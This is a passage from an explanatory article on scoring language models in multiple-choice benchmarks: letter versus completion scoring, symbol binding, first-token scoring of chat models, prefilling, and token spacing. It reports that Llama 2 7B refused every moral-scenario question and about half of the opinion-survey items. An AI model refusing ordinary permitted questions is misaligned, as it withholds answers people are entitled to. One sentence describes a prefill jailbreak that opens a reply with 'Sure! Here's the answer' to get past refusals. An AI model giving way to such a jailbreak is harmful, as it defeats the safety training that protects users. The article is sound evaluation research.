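| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

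The original code and HELM agree to within 2.4 points on every model, so cases like "Zygote" must be rare once the prompt contains solved examples. HELM could never give the higher score on an identical prompt, because a letter that is more probable than every other token is also more probable than the other three letters. But HELM gives the higher score for five of the eight models, so something besides the scoring rule, such as the wording of the prompt or the order of the examples, must also have made a small difference.

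The harness changed the ranking. LLaMA-65B came first under the other two programs but fell behind Falcon-40B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Falcon-7B rose from last place under the original code to fifth. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 38 points to 19, because the strong models lost points and three of the weak ones gained between 7 and 10. On a test this long, guessing nearly always scores within a point of 25%, so the gains were not luck. The weak models could partly tell right options from wrong ones, but scoring by letter did not show this.

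### What the harness was really comparing

LLaMA-65B scored 15 points lower with the harness than with the original code, which is puzzling given Hugging Face's account of the harness. A capable model that has just written "A." after a list of options should copy out the text of option A with near certainty. Scoring the text as well should therefore hardly affect the ranking, and the harness should have agreed with the original code.

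Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the harness, describe the old rule differently. They say the prompt listed the lettered options, but the program compared the probabilities of the option texts alone, without their letters. This account fits the scores better. Under that rule, the length and wording of each option mattered, as in completion scoring.

They also compared this rule with scoring by letter, using the same MMLU-style prompt for both and no solved examples. Mistral-7B scored 58.6% by letter and 48.3% by option text, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B scored 67.1% and 59.7%. Falcon-7B scored higher by text (29.1%) than by letter (25.4%). This is the same pattern as in Hugging Face's table, but here small differences in the prompt can't explain it.

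GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI's own model, is an extreme case. It got 72.4% on ARC's easier set with completion scoring and 26.5% with letter scoring. The researchers read its output and found that it was failing to follow the lettered format. They point out that if letter scoring had been the standard when they built the model, they might well have concluded that their training data was bad and wasted a lot of work and computing time on the wrong problem.

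### The fix, and what it left open

Volunteers, chiefly one with the username ollmer, rewrote the harness's MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models. It had considered which scoring rule was fairest and found no clear answer. Comparing only the four letters helps weak models somewhat, since it rules out every other reply. Requiring a written letter is closer to how people use a model, but it costs more to run and penalizes models that give the right answer in the wrong format. Fourrier gives cost as a main reason the leaderboard kept using probabilities.

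Hugging Face also froze the version of the harness it used, so that it tested every model on the leaderboard the same way. But the harness's developers kept changing it, and people who ran newer versions themselves got different scores.

Evaluations that score the same answer letters can still word the prompt differently. Fourrier's team tried several prompt layouts for MMLU and saw scores move by up to 30 points. The barest prompt contained only the question, and the one that worked best for most models listed the options with letters in parentheses. Listing the options changes the task, so some of the 30 points probably come from that and not from punctuation. Fourrier, however, argues that both prompts have the same content, so a model that knows the answer should do equally well on either. The original code computes the final score by pooling all the questions, and Biderman and colleagues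 note that averaging the 57 subject scores instead can change the result by several points.

In 2024 Stanford's group tried again to test all models the same way. In *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, Mai and Liang complain that developers reported scores from non-standard prompts and often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the test. Their main example is Google's announcement of Gemini Ultra, which compared its score of 90.0% with GPT-4's 86.4%. Gemini Ultra's score came from a method in which the model reasons in writing many times and the majority answer is used if enough of the attempts agree. GPT-4's score came from the ordinary prompt with five examples. With that prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4.

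Mai and Liang ran 25 models on all 57 subjects, with the same five examples per subject, and published every prompt and reply. They graded the letter each model wrote, because several companies no longer provided probabilities. Most of their scores were close to those the developers had reported, and the largest difference was 5.0 points. However, all eight models available only through their developers' services scored lower than reported, by about three points on average, while 13 of the 17 models with public weights scored slightly higher.

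| MMLU accuracy (%) | Developer's figure | Mai and Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 77.5 | 77.4 |

The companies may have chosen prompts that raised their models' scores, or the Stanford test may have suited chat models badly. Claude 3 replied in full sentences until Mai and Liang added an instruction to answer with a single letter, and Claude 2 accepted only prompts laid out as a conversation, so even the Stanford comparison did not use the same prompt for every model. In the developers' figures, PaLM 2 scores higher than Llama 3 70B and Claude 2.1 scores higher than Qwen1.5 72B, but the Stanford results reverse both rankings.

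The leaderboard moved to harder tests in June 2024, including a successor to MMLU, because the best models had reached human level on the old ones. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 after finding that its program had rejected correct answers to mathematics problems because of their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places. Hugging Face retired the leaderboard the following month, after evaluating over 11,000 models.

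Disclosure of scoring methods has improved mostly among people who use shared software. Biderman and colleagues say that people now commonly report scores with the task name and version from EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* (2026), which was at version 0.4.12 in May 2026. OpenAI has published some of its own test code. But model developers have often left out important details. Mixtral's technical report didn't state which format was used for ARC-Challenge, so Biderman and colleagues had to try different formats to find out. In their tests, Mixtral scored 56.7% with completion scoring and 81.3% by letter, and only scoring by letter gave results in line with the published score.

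## When a model learns to answer by letter: ARC-Challenge and MMLU during training

Mixtral scores much higher when answering by letter than by completion, while GPT-NeoX-20B scores much lower. The difference comes from whether a model has learned to connect each option's letter with the text beside it, a skill that models pick up at some point in training. Until a model learns this, it stays near chance on a lettered test however much it knows. Its score can jump once it does, even if it has learned little else.

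### The same questions with and without letters

Gu and colleagues scored their 15 base models both ways, with five solved examples each time. Eight of the models got between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge when answering by letter, about what guessing would give. When scored by completion, the same eight got between 31% and 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | ARC-Challenge, letters | ARC-Challenge, completion | MMLU, letters | MMLU, completion |
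|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 37.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| OLMo-7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| StableLM2-1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
| OLMo-7B-0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Falcon-7B is more than four times the size of StableLM2-1.6B. On ARC-Challenge, it scores slightly higher than the smaller model by completion but 23 points lower by letter. For the strongest models, completion scoring is the misleading method. Llama3-70B gets 31% of the questions wrong by completion but 6.3% by letter.

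Meta's model card reports a score of 78.6% for Llama 3 8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge", while Hugging Face's leaderboard reported 60.2% under the same test name. Meta scored the model's choice of answer letter, and the leaderboard scored the text of each answer as a completion. The choice of method also changes how models compare. Llama 3 8B led Llama 2 13B by less than a point on the leaderboard but by 11 points in Meta's figures.

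### Connecting a letter with an answer

Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call the skill of matching each option to its letter symbol binding. They gave GPT-3 a question with the options pizza (A), lollipop (B) and French beans (C), and it picked A. When they swapped the pizza and the French beans, it picked A again, even though A was now French beans.

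To measure the skill, they put each question's options in every possible order, which gives 24 orders for four options. They then calculated the share of orders in which the model picked its most frequent option. A model that always says A gets 25%, the lowest possible result, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model that picks the same option wherever it appears gets 100%, even if that option is wrong.

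Two descendants of GPT-3 were very steady on 100 questions from OpenBookQA. These were Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on computer code, and the largest InstructGPT model, which it had trained to follow instructions. GPT-3 did about half as well, and GPT-2 and a smaller InstructGPT model were close to 25%. Robinson and colleagues suggest that code teaches symbol binding because programs constantly use symbols to stand for other things. But a version of GPT-2 trained on code did no better than the original, so size probably matters too.

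Codex also shows that the same training can change the two kinds of score by very different amounts. With the best completion formula, GPT-3 got 57.4% on OpenBookQA and Codex got 65.6%. With letters, GPT-3 got 41.4% and Codex got 83.0%. Codex's extra training was on Python files, which probably didn't teach it that much school science.

Shuffling the options doesn't fully isolate the skill, since a model that can't answer the question may also change its choice when the order changes. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, avoided this problem by putting the answer in the question. One item in their Colors test reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" and offers four lettered colours. Every model they tested could give the correct colour without the letters, so any mistake on the lettered version is a failure to handle the format.

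### Inside the model

Wiegreffe and colleagues also looked at how three small instruction-tuned models produce the letter. They used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They ran the same question twice, once with the right answer at A and once at B, then copied the state at the end of the prompt from the second run into the first. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, copying the state from an early layer did not change the answer, but copying it from layer 24 or later switched the answer from A to B.

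Layer 24 mattered most on both the Colors test and HellaSwag, which is much harder for the model. On HellaSwag, the researchers traced the layer's effect to a single attention head, a component that carries information from earlier parts of the text to the current position. Later layers mostly raised the probability of the letter already chosen.

The process took longer with unusual labels. When the options were marked Q, Z, R and X, the Olmo model first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the given labels at layer 29. This may be why some models do badly with unfamiliar labels. But the layer-by-layer results come from questions the models got right, so they provide little evidence about how mistakes arise.

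Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model has one store of facts and a separate skill for reporting them by letter. They followed 230 simple facts, such as the capital of France, through six question formats, using copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 105 points in training. If the facts were in a shared store, a fact that the model could already give in one format should appear in any other format it had learned to use. In 47.9% of the 1,031 cases they could check, the fact did not appear on time. Facts that the model first got right in multiple choice often appeared late, or never, as completions.

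The test counts a format as learned once the model gets a quarter of the facts right in it. That is a little early, so some facts may have come late only because the model was still learning the format. But the researchers also found, in other models, small sets of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one experiment, switching off such a set cut accuracy on its own fact and format by between 29% and 89%, and changed accuracy on other facts and formats by at most 8%. A low score on lettered questions can therefore mean that the model lacks the format skill, that it can reach the fact only in another format, or that it does not know the fact.

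### When the skill appears

Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on MMLU's validation questions during training. When the model answered by letter, its accuracy stayed at chance until it had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, then began to rise. Its accuracy when scored by completion was above chance and improving well before then, and later levelled off while the lettered score kept rising. The model was therefore learning about MMLU's 57 subjects during the first 400 billion tokens, although the lettered score alone would suggest that it started learning all of them at once after that point.

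The Colors test shows the change more directly. The accuracy of a slightly later 7B Olmo base model on this test rose from near chance to almost 100% between training steps 80,000 and 100,000, while the model still did poorly on harder benchmarks. At first the model scored the right letter only slightly higher than the others, and the gap kept growing long after accuracy was high.

### Whether a higher MMLU score means more knowledge

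The Allen Institute announced OLMo-7B-0424, the successor to OLMo-7B, as a 24-point improvement on MMLU. In the table above, the lettered score rises by 26 points, from 28.3% to 54.4%, while the completion score rises by 1.9 points. Completion scoring may miss some of what the newer model learned, and its ARC-Challenge score without letters rose by almost 5 points. Still, most of the 26 points must come from the format. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports that the newer model's training text included instruction data.

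They call this practice training on the test task, as distinct from training on the test questions, which is cheating. A developer might add question-and-answer text to the training data, or choose between data mixtures based on benchmark scores. The researchers regard both as acceptable or at least unavoidable. One of their examples is StableLM2, the small model that beat Falcon-7B when answering by letter, because its developers rewrote some of its training data to look more like question answering.

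To find out how much this matters, they took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and split them by whether training took place before or after November 2023. They then fitted this formula to the scores:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the amount below which models only guess, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number of interest, θ, is the average lead of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. On MMLU it was 7.3 points.

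Next, they trained all 56 models further, with three passes through the same set of about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks. Many older models rose from chance to well above it. The newer models gained much less, and their lead shrank to 0.5 points.

The practice questions could have taught the older models facts as well as the format, so the researchers also changed the format without giving the models any practice. They switched ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag from their usual completion scoring to answering by letter, and switched MMLU from letters to completion scoring.

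| Size of the gap between newer and older models (points) | Completion | Letters | Letters, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. If newer models had memorized MMLU's questions, adding letters to the answer choices should not have given them a similar lead on two other benchmarks. Completion scores level off for strong models, so they could hide a real difference in knowledge. The practice experiment doesn't have that problem, and it supports the same conclusion.

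The comparison is between models trained with equal computation. Newer models were often trained with more, and those may well have learned more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B, which took about as much computation to train but is far more expensive to run. But they dispute that newer models learned much more from the same amount of computation.

Practice also changed which models looked promising. Before practice, every Pythia model scored at chance on lettered MMLU, so building a larger one seemed pointless. After practice, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all improved with computation at about the same rate. Among the older models, scores first rose above chance at roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B before practice, and at roughly that of Pythia 410M after 64,000 practice questions. Much of the sudden rise on MMLU, which researchers call emergence,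 came from the format.

### How developers test base models now

Gu and colleagues recommend scoring every model on every benchmark both ways and reporting the higher result. This gives weak models an informative completion score and strong models a lettered score that does not understate their ability.

A weak model may favour a particular letter. Gu and colleagues argue that such a model would score near chance, because the right answers are spread fairly evenly over the letters, and the rule would then use its completion score instead. They considered rotating the options through every position but decided that the small benefit didn't justify the extra computation. They also tested minor changes to the prompt or the solved examples. For five models on three benchmarks, averaging over these variants changed the score by at most 1.4 points.

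A more serious problem is that the rule puts two different measurements in one column. Under the rule, the MMLU score rises from 40.5% for OLMo-7B to 54.4% for OLMo-7B-0424, mainly because the first is a completion score and the second is a lettered one. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prefer completion scoring for tests of knowledge when the aim is to predict how models will improve with scale. Publishing both scores would resolve most of this without additional runs, since the rule already requires running both formats.

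In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) object that picking the better format for each benchmark shows the gap between formats but doesn't explain it. They tested 22 newer models without solved examples. On average, the models scored higher with letters on ARC-Challenge (77.8% against 41.5%) and with completion on HellaSwag (70.8% against 34.4%). Symbol binding can't be the whole explanation, because the same models handle letters well on ARC-Challenge. The researchers point to how the questions are written, because "Which of the following" needs a list of options, while HellaSwag asks for the next piece of a text, which base models learn to produce. Solved examples narrow the gap, and Gu and colleagues found almost no gap for Llama3-70B on HellaSwag when the prompt included five.

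Lee and colleagues propose a small classifier that chooses the format for each question, and report large gains. But the classifier's input includes the index of the answer, which could help it choose the format more likely to produce that answer.

Developers still make exceptions to save computation. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on a small model with a fully public training record, follows the rule of Gu and colleagues on most tasks but lists only lettered scores for MMLU in its main comparison. Its own model scores 25.9% after 400 billion tokens, and OLMo 2 1B scores 26.9% after 4 trillion. These scores are too close to chance to compare the models' knowledge. They also show that training on more text doesn't guarantee that a model learns to answer by letter, since OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as much text as OLMo-7B-0424 had been when that model's lettered score began to climb.

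Developers use small models to choose the data and design for large ones. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) found that their small trial models scored at chance on some tasks and that many differences were hard to tell from noise. They therefore grouped similar tasks, used substitute measures for small models, and either added questions to the noisiest tasks or dropped them.

The 2025 NeurIPS conference included a competition to design better tests of this kind. The organizers provided models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, saved at many points in training. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), an account by the organizers and winners, shows that lettered MMLU scores for such models mostly fluctuate around 25% during the first 200 billion tokens. With a completion version called MMLU-Var, scores rise steadily and the larger models score higher. Entrants had to improve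 on that version. Half of an entry's mark depended on how smoothly scores rose, 40% on whether a model trained on scientific text beat one trained on general web text, and 10% on whether the ranking of two model designs stayed the same. HellaSwag scores rose smoothly, but the benchmark got zero on the second part. Of 128 registered teams, 12 submitted a working entry.

One winning team, Noor, replaced accuracy with a confidence margin:

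margin = log P(right answer) − log P(most probable distractor)

Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.20 and the best distractor 0.30, and later in training they are 0.24 and 0.26. The model is wrong both times, so accuracy doesn't change, but the margin, measured as the difference in log-probability, rises from −0.41 to −0.08. The comparison with the distractor seems important. Another team, Shaikespear, measured only the right answer's probability, and its score on a harder successor to MMLU fell from 0.75 to 0.63. A model that is only becoming more fluent will give a well-written answer a higher probability whether or not it is true.

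Noor and a third team, Morai, also removed questions on which the models did not improve. Morai kept the best half, which raised its mark from 0.72 to 0.80. This is partly circular, since questions chosen for their rising scores will produce a rising curve. The organizers kept some of the saved models hidden to limit the problem, but the chosen questions may work less well on models trained in other ways. TII and EleutherAI have since added the winning benchmarks to EleutherAI's testing program.

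## Chat models: the first token against the written answer

Most chat models can match letters to options, but many begin their replies with something other than a letter. First-token scoring still picks one of the four letters, even if all are improbable. This problem mattered little in Hugging Face's comparison of programs for scoring MMLU, which used base models and five solved examples. But evaluators often give chat models no examples, and these models have learned in training to reply in sentences.

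### A right answer that scores as wrong

Take a made-up item: in which year did Tim Berners-Lee invent the World Wide Web? The options are 1969 (A), 1979 (B), 1989 (C) and 1999 (D). The biography on W3C's *Tim Berners-Lee* page gives 1989, so C is right. A chat model might give the first token of its reply these probabilities, which are also made up:

| First token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
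|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.900 | |
| The | 0.070 | |
| A | 0.012 | 60% |
| B | 0.001 | 5% |
| C (correct) | 0.006 | 30% |
| D | 0.001 | 5% |
| All others together | 0.010 | |

When allowed to answer in full, the model writes "Sure! Berners-Lee invented the Web in 1989, so the answer is C." First-token scoring picks A, the answer letter with the highest probability as the first token, and marks the model wrong. Dividing A's probability by the answer letters' total of 0.02 would give a confidence of 60% in A, although the model was very unlikely to start with any answer letter.

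Some of A's lead may be unrelated to 1969, because "A" is also an English word and one of the most common words to start a sentence, as *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) points out. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem misinterpretation and gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C". It uses misalignment for the other problem, in which the most probable first token isn't an option letter.

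Misalignment is much more common in some models than in others. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight open chat models on MMLU without solved examples. The most probable first token was a valid letter on 85.9% of questions for Qwen2 7B and on 9.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. It was never a valid letter for two Gemma models, which always opened with "The".

### How often the letter and the reply disagree

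In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two readings question by question in six chat models: three sizes of Llama 2, two versions of Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8x7B. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions. They kept 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, which have no right answer, and showed each one ten times with the options in a different order.

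The researchers still had to determine which option each written reply had chosen. Searching the OpinionQA replies for a letter followed by a full stop gave the right result only 55% of the time, so they labelled 2,070 replies by hand and trained a copy of Mistral 7B on most of them. It classified 99% of the rest correctly. Some replies were hard even for people to classify, such as one that chose "C or D" and one that discussed the question without choosing an option.

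On OpinionQA, the first-token letter differed from the written answer on 66.2% of items for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. The table shows MMLU results, for which the prompt included the instruction "only give a single letter". The Gemma result comes from the group's follow-up paper, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

| MMLU (%) | Letter and reply disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
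|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |

After correction for guessing, Gemma 7B's score is about 7% when its answer is taken from the first token and 34% when it is taken from the written reply. Someone who saw only the first figure would conclude that the model could answer almost none of the questions without guessing.

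Comparing accuracy misses much of the disagreement between the first token and the written answer. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the two accuracy scores differ by 0.4 points, but the chosen options differ on one question in ten. The accuracy gap is smaller because some disagreements cancel out, and in others both options are wrong. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) shows an MMLU item about whether someone who brakes to avoid a ball, or teaches children the xylophone, has done something clearly wrong. C had the highest letter probability and the written reply gave B, but the sensible answer is D, that neither is wrong.

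The mismatch rate also depends on the prompt. When Lyu and colleagues ended their prompt with "The correct answer is", the first-token letter matched the written answer on only 39.2% of MMLU questions for Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 85% to 90% for the two Mistral 7B models in the table above. A model may be as likely to continue that phrase with the text of an option as with its letter.

### Refusals

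Llama 2 7B refused to answer about half of the OpinionQA items, either by choosing the surveys' "Refused" option or by writing that it had no personal opinions. The largest Llama 2 model refused less than 10% of the time. Refusals explain a large part of the mismatch between the first token and the written answer on these questions, but a considerable part remains when they are excluded.

Llama 2 7B also refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so it scored zero on them when graded by its written replies. First-token scoring still assigns it a letter for each question. The subject makes up about 6% of the test, so a model that guesses at random on it would gain about 1.6 points of overall accuracy over one that refuses. Neither score measures moral knowledge well, but the written-reply score reflects the refusals a user would see.

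Refusals can also make a model look more reliable than it is. In *My Answer is C*, five of the six models' written answers to the survey questions changed less than their first-token answers when the options were reordered. But a model that refuses every time is perfectly consistent, so refusals probably made the smaller Llama 2 models look more consistent. In the follow-up paper, Llama 2 7B's written answers on "moral scenarios" scored perfectly for not favouring any letter, because the model had refused every question.

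### Asking for a letter first

Wang, Ma and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch between the first token and the written answer by telling models how to reply. They tested three instructions on OpinionQA: choose one of the options, give only a single letter, and start the answer with a single letter. As the instructions became stricter, mismatch fell for every model except Mistral 7B v0.2, but it didn't disappear.

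A fourth prompt showed the format with a dummy question that ended "Answer: C". For five of the six models, this produced more mismatch than the strictest instruction. Under first-token scoring, Llama 2 70B chose C about 85% of the time with the dummy question, compared with 32% with the strictest instruction. Its written replies were spread much more evenly, so the example biased the letter probabilities toward C more than it biased the text.

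*Look at the Text* tests whether written answers are also more stable than first-token answers when the question changes. The researchers added typos, swapped words, moved the options, and added the options "No correct answer", "Refuse" and "I don't know". Written answers were more stable for Gemma 7B and two Llama 2 models. With the extra options, first-token answers changed on up to nearly 70% of questions. For Mistral 7B, both kinds of answer changed about a quarter of the time. Mistral usually starts its response with the option letter, so the two methods mostly record the same answer.

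The researchers also tried reading a later token, because Llama 2 always began with a space and Gemma usually began by repeating "Answer:". This helped slightly, but written answers were still more stable. A fixed rule like this can also fail when the prompt changes. Under the prompt that Cappelletti and colleagues used, Gemma 7B began with "The".

### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones follow instructions better. But *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models can still be about to write something other than what the examiner is scoring. The prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note about the passage would get the question right. The allowed replies were 10, 30, 50, 70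 and 90.

With written reasoning switched off, three Qwen3 models nearly always answered the quoted question first, and their most probable first token was an answer letter on at least 95% of 64 items. They gave their forecasts afterwards, but the examiner compared the probabilities of the five numbers at the first position. In a test on 240 passages, the resulting forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader would get right. When the researchers deleted the quoted question's instruction, the three models no longer began with a letter.

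*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gives its most likely first token an average probability of 0.995. Forcing the model to start with one of its other top 20 tokens hardly changed how often it reached the right answer, so the first token barely predicts whether the model will be right.

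Neither paper repeats the full comparison of first-token letters and written replies on MMLU. The mismatch rates for Llama 2 and Gemma 7B shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

### Starting the reply for the model

Cappelletti and colleagues propose prefilling, which means writing the first few words of the model's reply for it. Their standard opening is "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The model continues from these words as if it had written them, and the examiner compares the probabilities of the answer letters at that point. This requires no extra training and still only one step.

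| MMLU (%) | Letter is the top first token | Same, prefilled | Accuracy, first token | Same, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 56.4 | 45.9 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 72.1 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Gemma 2 9B gained 38 points, but Llama 3.1 8B gained only five, even though its first token would rarely have been an answer letter. The ranking of the four letters can still be informative when all of them are improbable. How informative it is varies by model, and the examiner can't tell from the accuracy alone.

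Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of letters to the prompt was less reliable than prefilling. It raised Gemma 2 9B to 70.2% on MMLU but lowered Mistral NeMo from 65.1% to 58.1%. The wording of the prefilled text mattered little on MMLU, where each model's scores across ten wordings had a standard deviation of less than one point.

On most benchmarks, prefilled scores were close to or higher than those from free written replies. Written replies scored noticeably higher on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, and on ARC-Challenge, probably because prefilling makes the model choose an option before any reasoning is written out. Cappelletti and colleagues compared overall accuracy, so they did not show that a model picks the same option with both methods.

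Prefilling also hides refusals. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which someone starts a model's reply with words such as "Sure! Here's the answer" to make it comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. A prefilled score therefore shows what a model picks once it has started to answer. Prefilling doesn't supply knowledge either. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that a generic opening of this kind doesn't help when there are no options to choose from.

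Guo and colleagues got a similarly mixed result when they prefilled the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The Qwen3 forecasts ranked a question the reader got right above one it got wrong 62% of the time, up from 49% (chance is 50%). But their squared error was still slightly higher than if every forecast had been 50%.

### The space before the letter

The space before the answer letter is a smaller detail that affects even models that are ready to answer with a letter. Many language models have one token for "D" and another for "D" with a space in front of it (tokens 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1). An examiner can put the space in the prompt and compare the bare letters, or end the prompt at the colon in "Answer:" and compare the letters with their spaces. Published studies have done both.

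*Mind the Gap* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense, 2025) tested both ways of handling the space on 15 base and chat models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Keeping the space with the letter raised all 15 models' MMLU scores, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. A tokenizer normally joins the space to the letter in running text, so a prompt that ends in a separate space is unusual input for the model. The largest effect was on HellaSwag, where Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11 points.

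Including the space with the letters also changed which model came first on MMLU. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B 82.3% to 81.9% with the bare letters, but Qwen led 83.2% to 82.6% with the space included. Both leads are under one point, so it is safer to treat the two models as tied.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend always keeping the space with the letter. This is a good default, but it needs checking for each model and set of options. Guo and colleagues found cases in which adding a space to numerical options gave all of them the same first token, the space itself. That token can then have a high probability, but it can't be used to tell the options apart. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned in writing before answering, keeping the space with the letter or separating it made no significant difference to accuracy.

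### Finding the cause of a mismatch

The letter and the reply can disagree because of the scoring method, poor instruction-following or a lack of knowledge. To tell these causes apart, the evaluator needs to check the total probability of the option letters, the most probable token overall and the full reply.

In the Berners-Lee example, the letters have a total probability of 0.02, and the reply clearly names the right option. The model knew the answer, but the scoring method failed to detect it. If the prompt had asked for only a single letter, the model would also have failed to follow an instruction. That matters to someone whose software needs a bare letter, but it shouldn't lower a score meant to measure knowledge.

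If the most probable first token and the written reply give the same wrong option, the scoring method didn't cause the error. The model may not know the fact, or it may have failed to link the answer to its letter (symbol binding). Asking the question in another format can help distinguish these causes.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) measure two kinds of error separately in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. They check whether the model's most probable token is one of the candidate answers. If it isn't, they count the error as a problem with format or instruction-following. If it is, they subtract the highest-scoring wrong candidate's score from the right candidate's, and a negative result means the model chose wrongly among the candidates. On a benchmark such as MMLU, this second group would also include questions the model can't answer.

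Guo and colleagues suggest treating a median total probability below 0.5 for the permitted answers as a warning, though probabilities with a low total can still be informative. They tested lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's confidence. One of its methods asks the model whether a proposed answer is true or false and reads the probability of "True". On MMLU questions, "True" and "False" together typically had a probability below one in a billion because the Qwen3 models were about to write something else. The library's score distinguished the models' correct answers from their incorrect ones no better than chance. Comparing "True" with "False" at the same position still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 66% of the time.

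### Where first-token scoring still works

First-token scoring suits base models that have learned to answer by letter, especially when the prompt includes solved examples. Their written replies are often weaker evidence. Lyu and colleagues tested the first LLaMA 7B on MMLU without examples and found that the first-token letter matched the written reply on only 25.2% of questions, about as often as two independent guesses would match.

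The method is also useful when researchers need thousands of readings, for example to follow a model through training or to repeat a question with small changes. The prompt must otherwise stay exactly the same. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) uses letter probabilities to measure small shifts in a model's preference. For one model, moving the instruction from a separate user message into the existing one changed the probability of the option under study by a factor of ten or more in over a third of the readings.

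Letter probabilities can also be used to estimate a model's confidence, though the estimates are more trustworthy for base models than for chat models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy on MMLU. When the space before the letter was included in the letter's token, the gap was 1.7 percentage points for the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 20.4 for the chat version. Both versions answered about 58% of the questions correctly, so chat training changed the model's confidence far more than its score.

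Examiners can't use first-token scoring on services that hide token probabilities. It also works poorly for models that reason before replying, because their first token belongs to the reasoning. Switching the reasoning off, as Guo and colleagues did with Qwen3, lets examiners read the answer letter from the first token again, but the score only reflects how the model performs when it has to answer immediately. To test a reasoning model as people normally use it, examiners have to let it finish and find the answer in the text.

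## MMLU-Pro and GPQA: answers given after written reasoning

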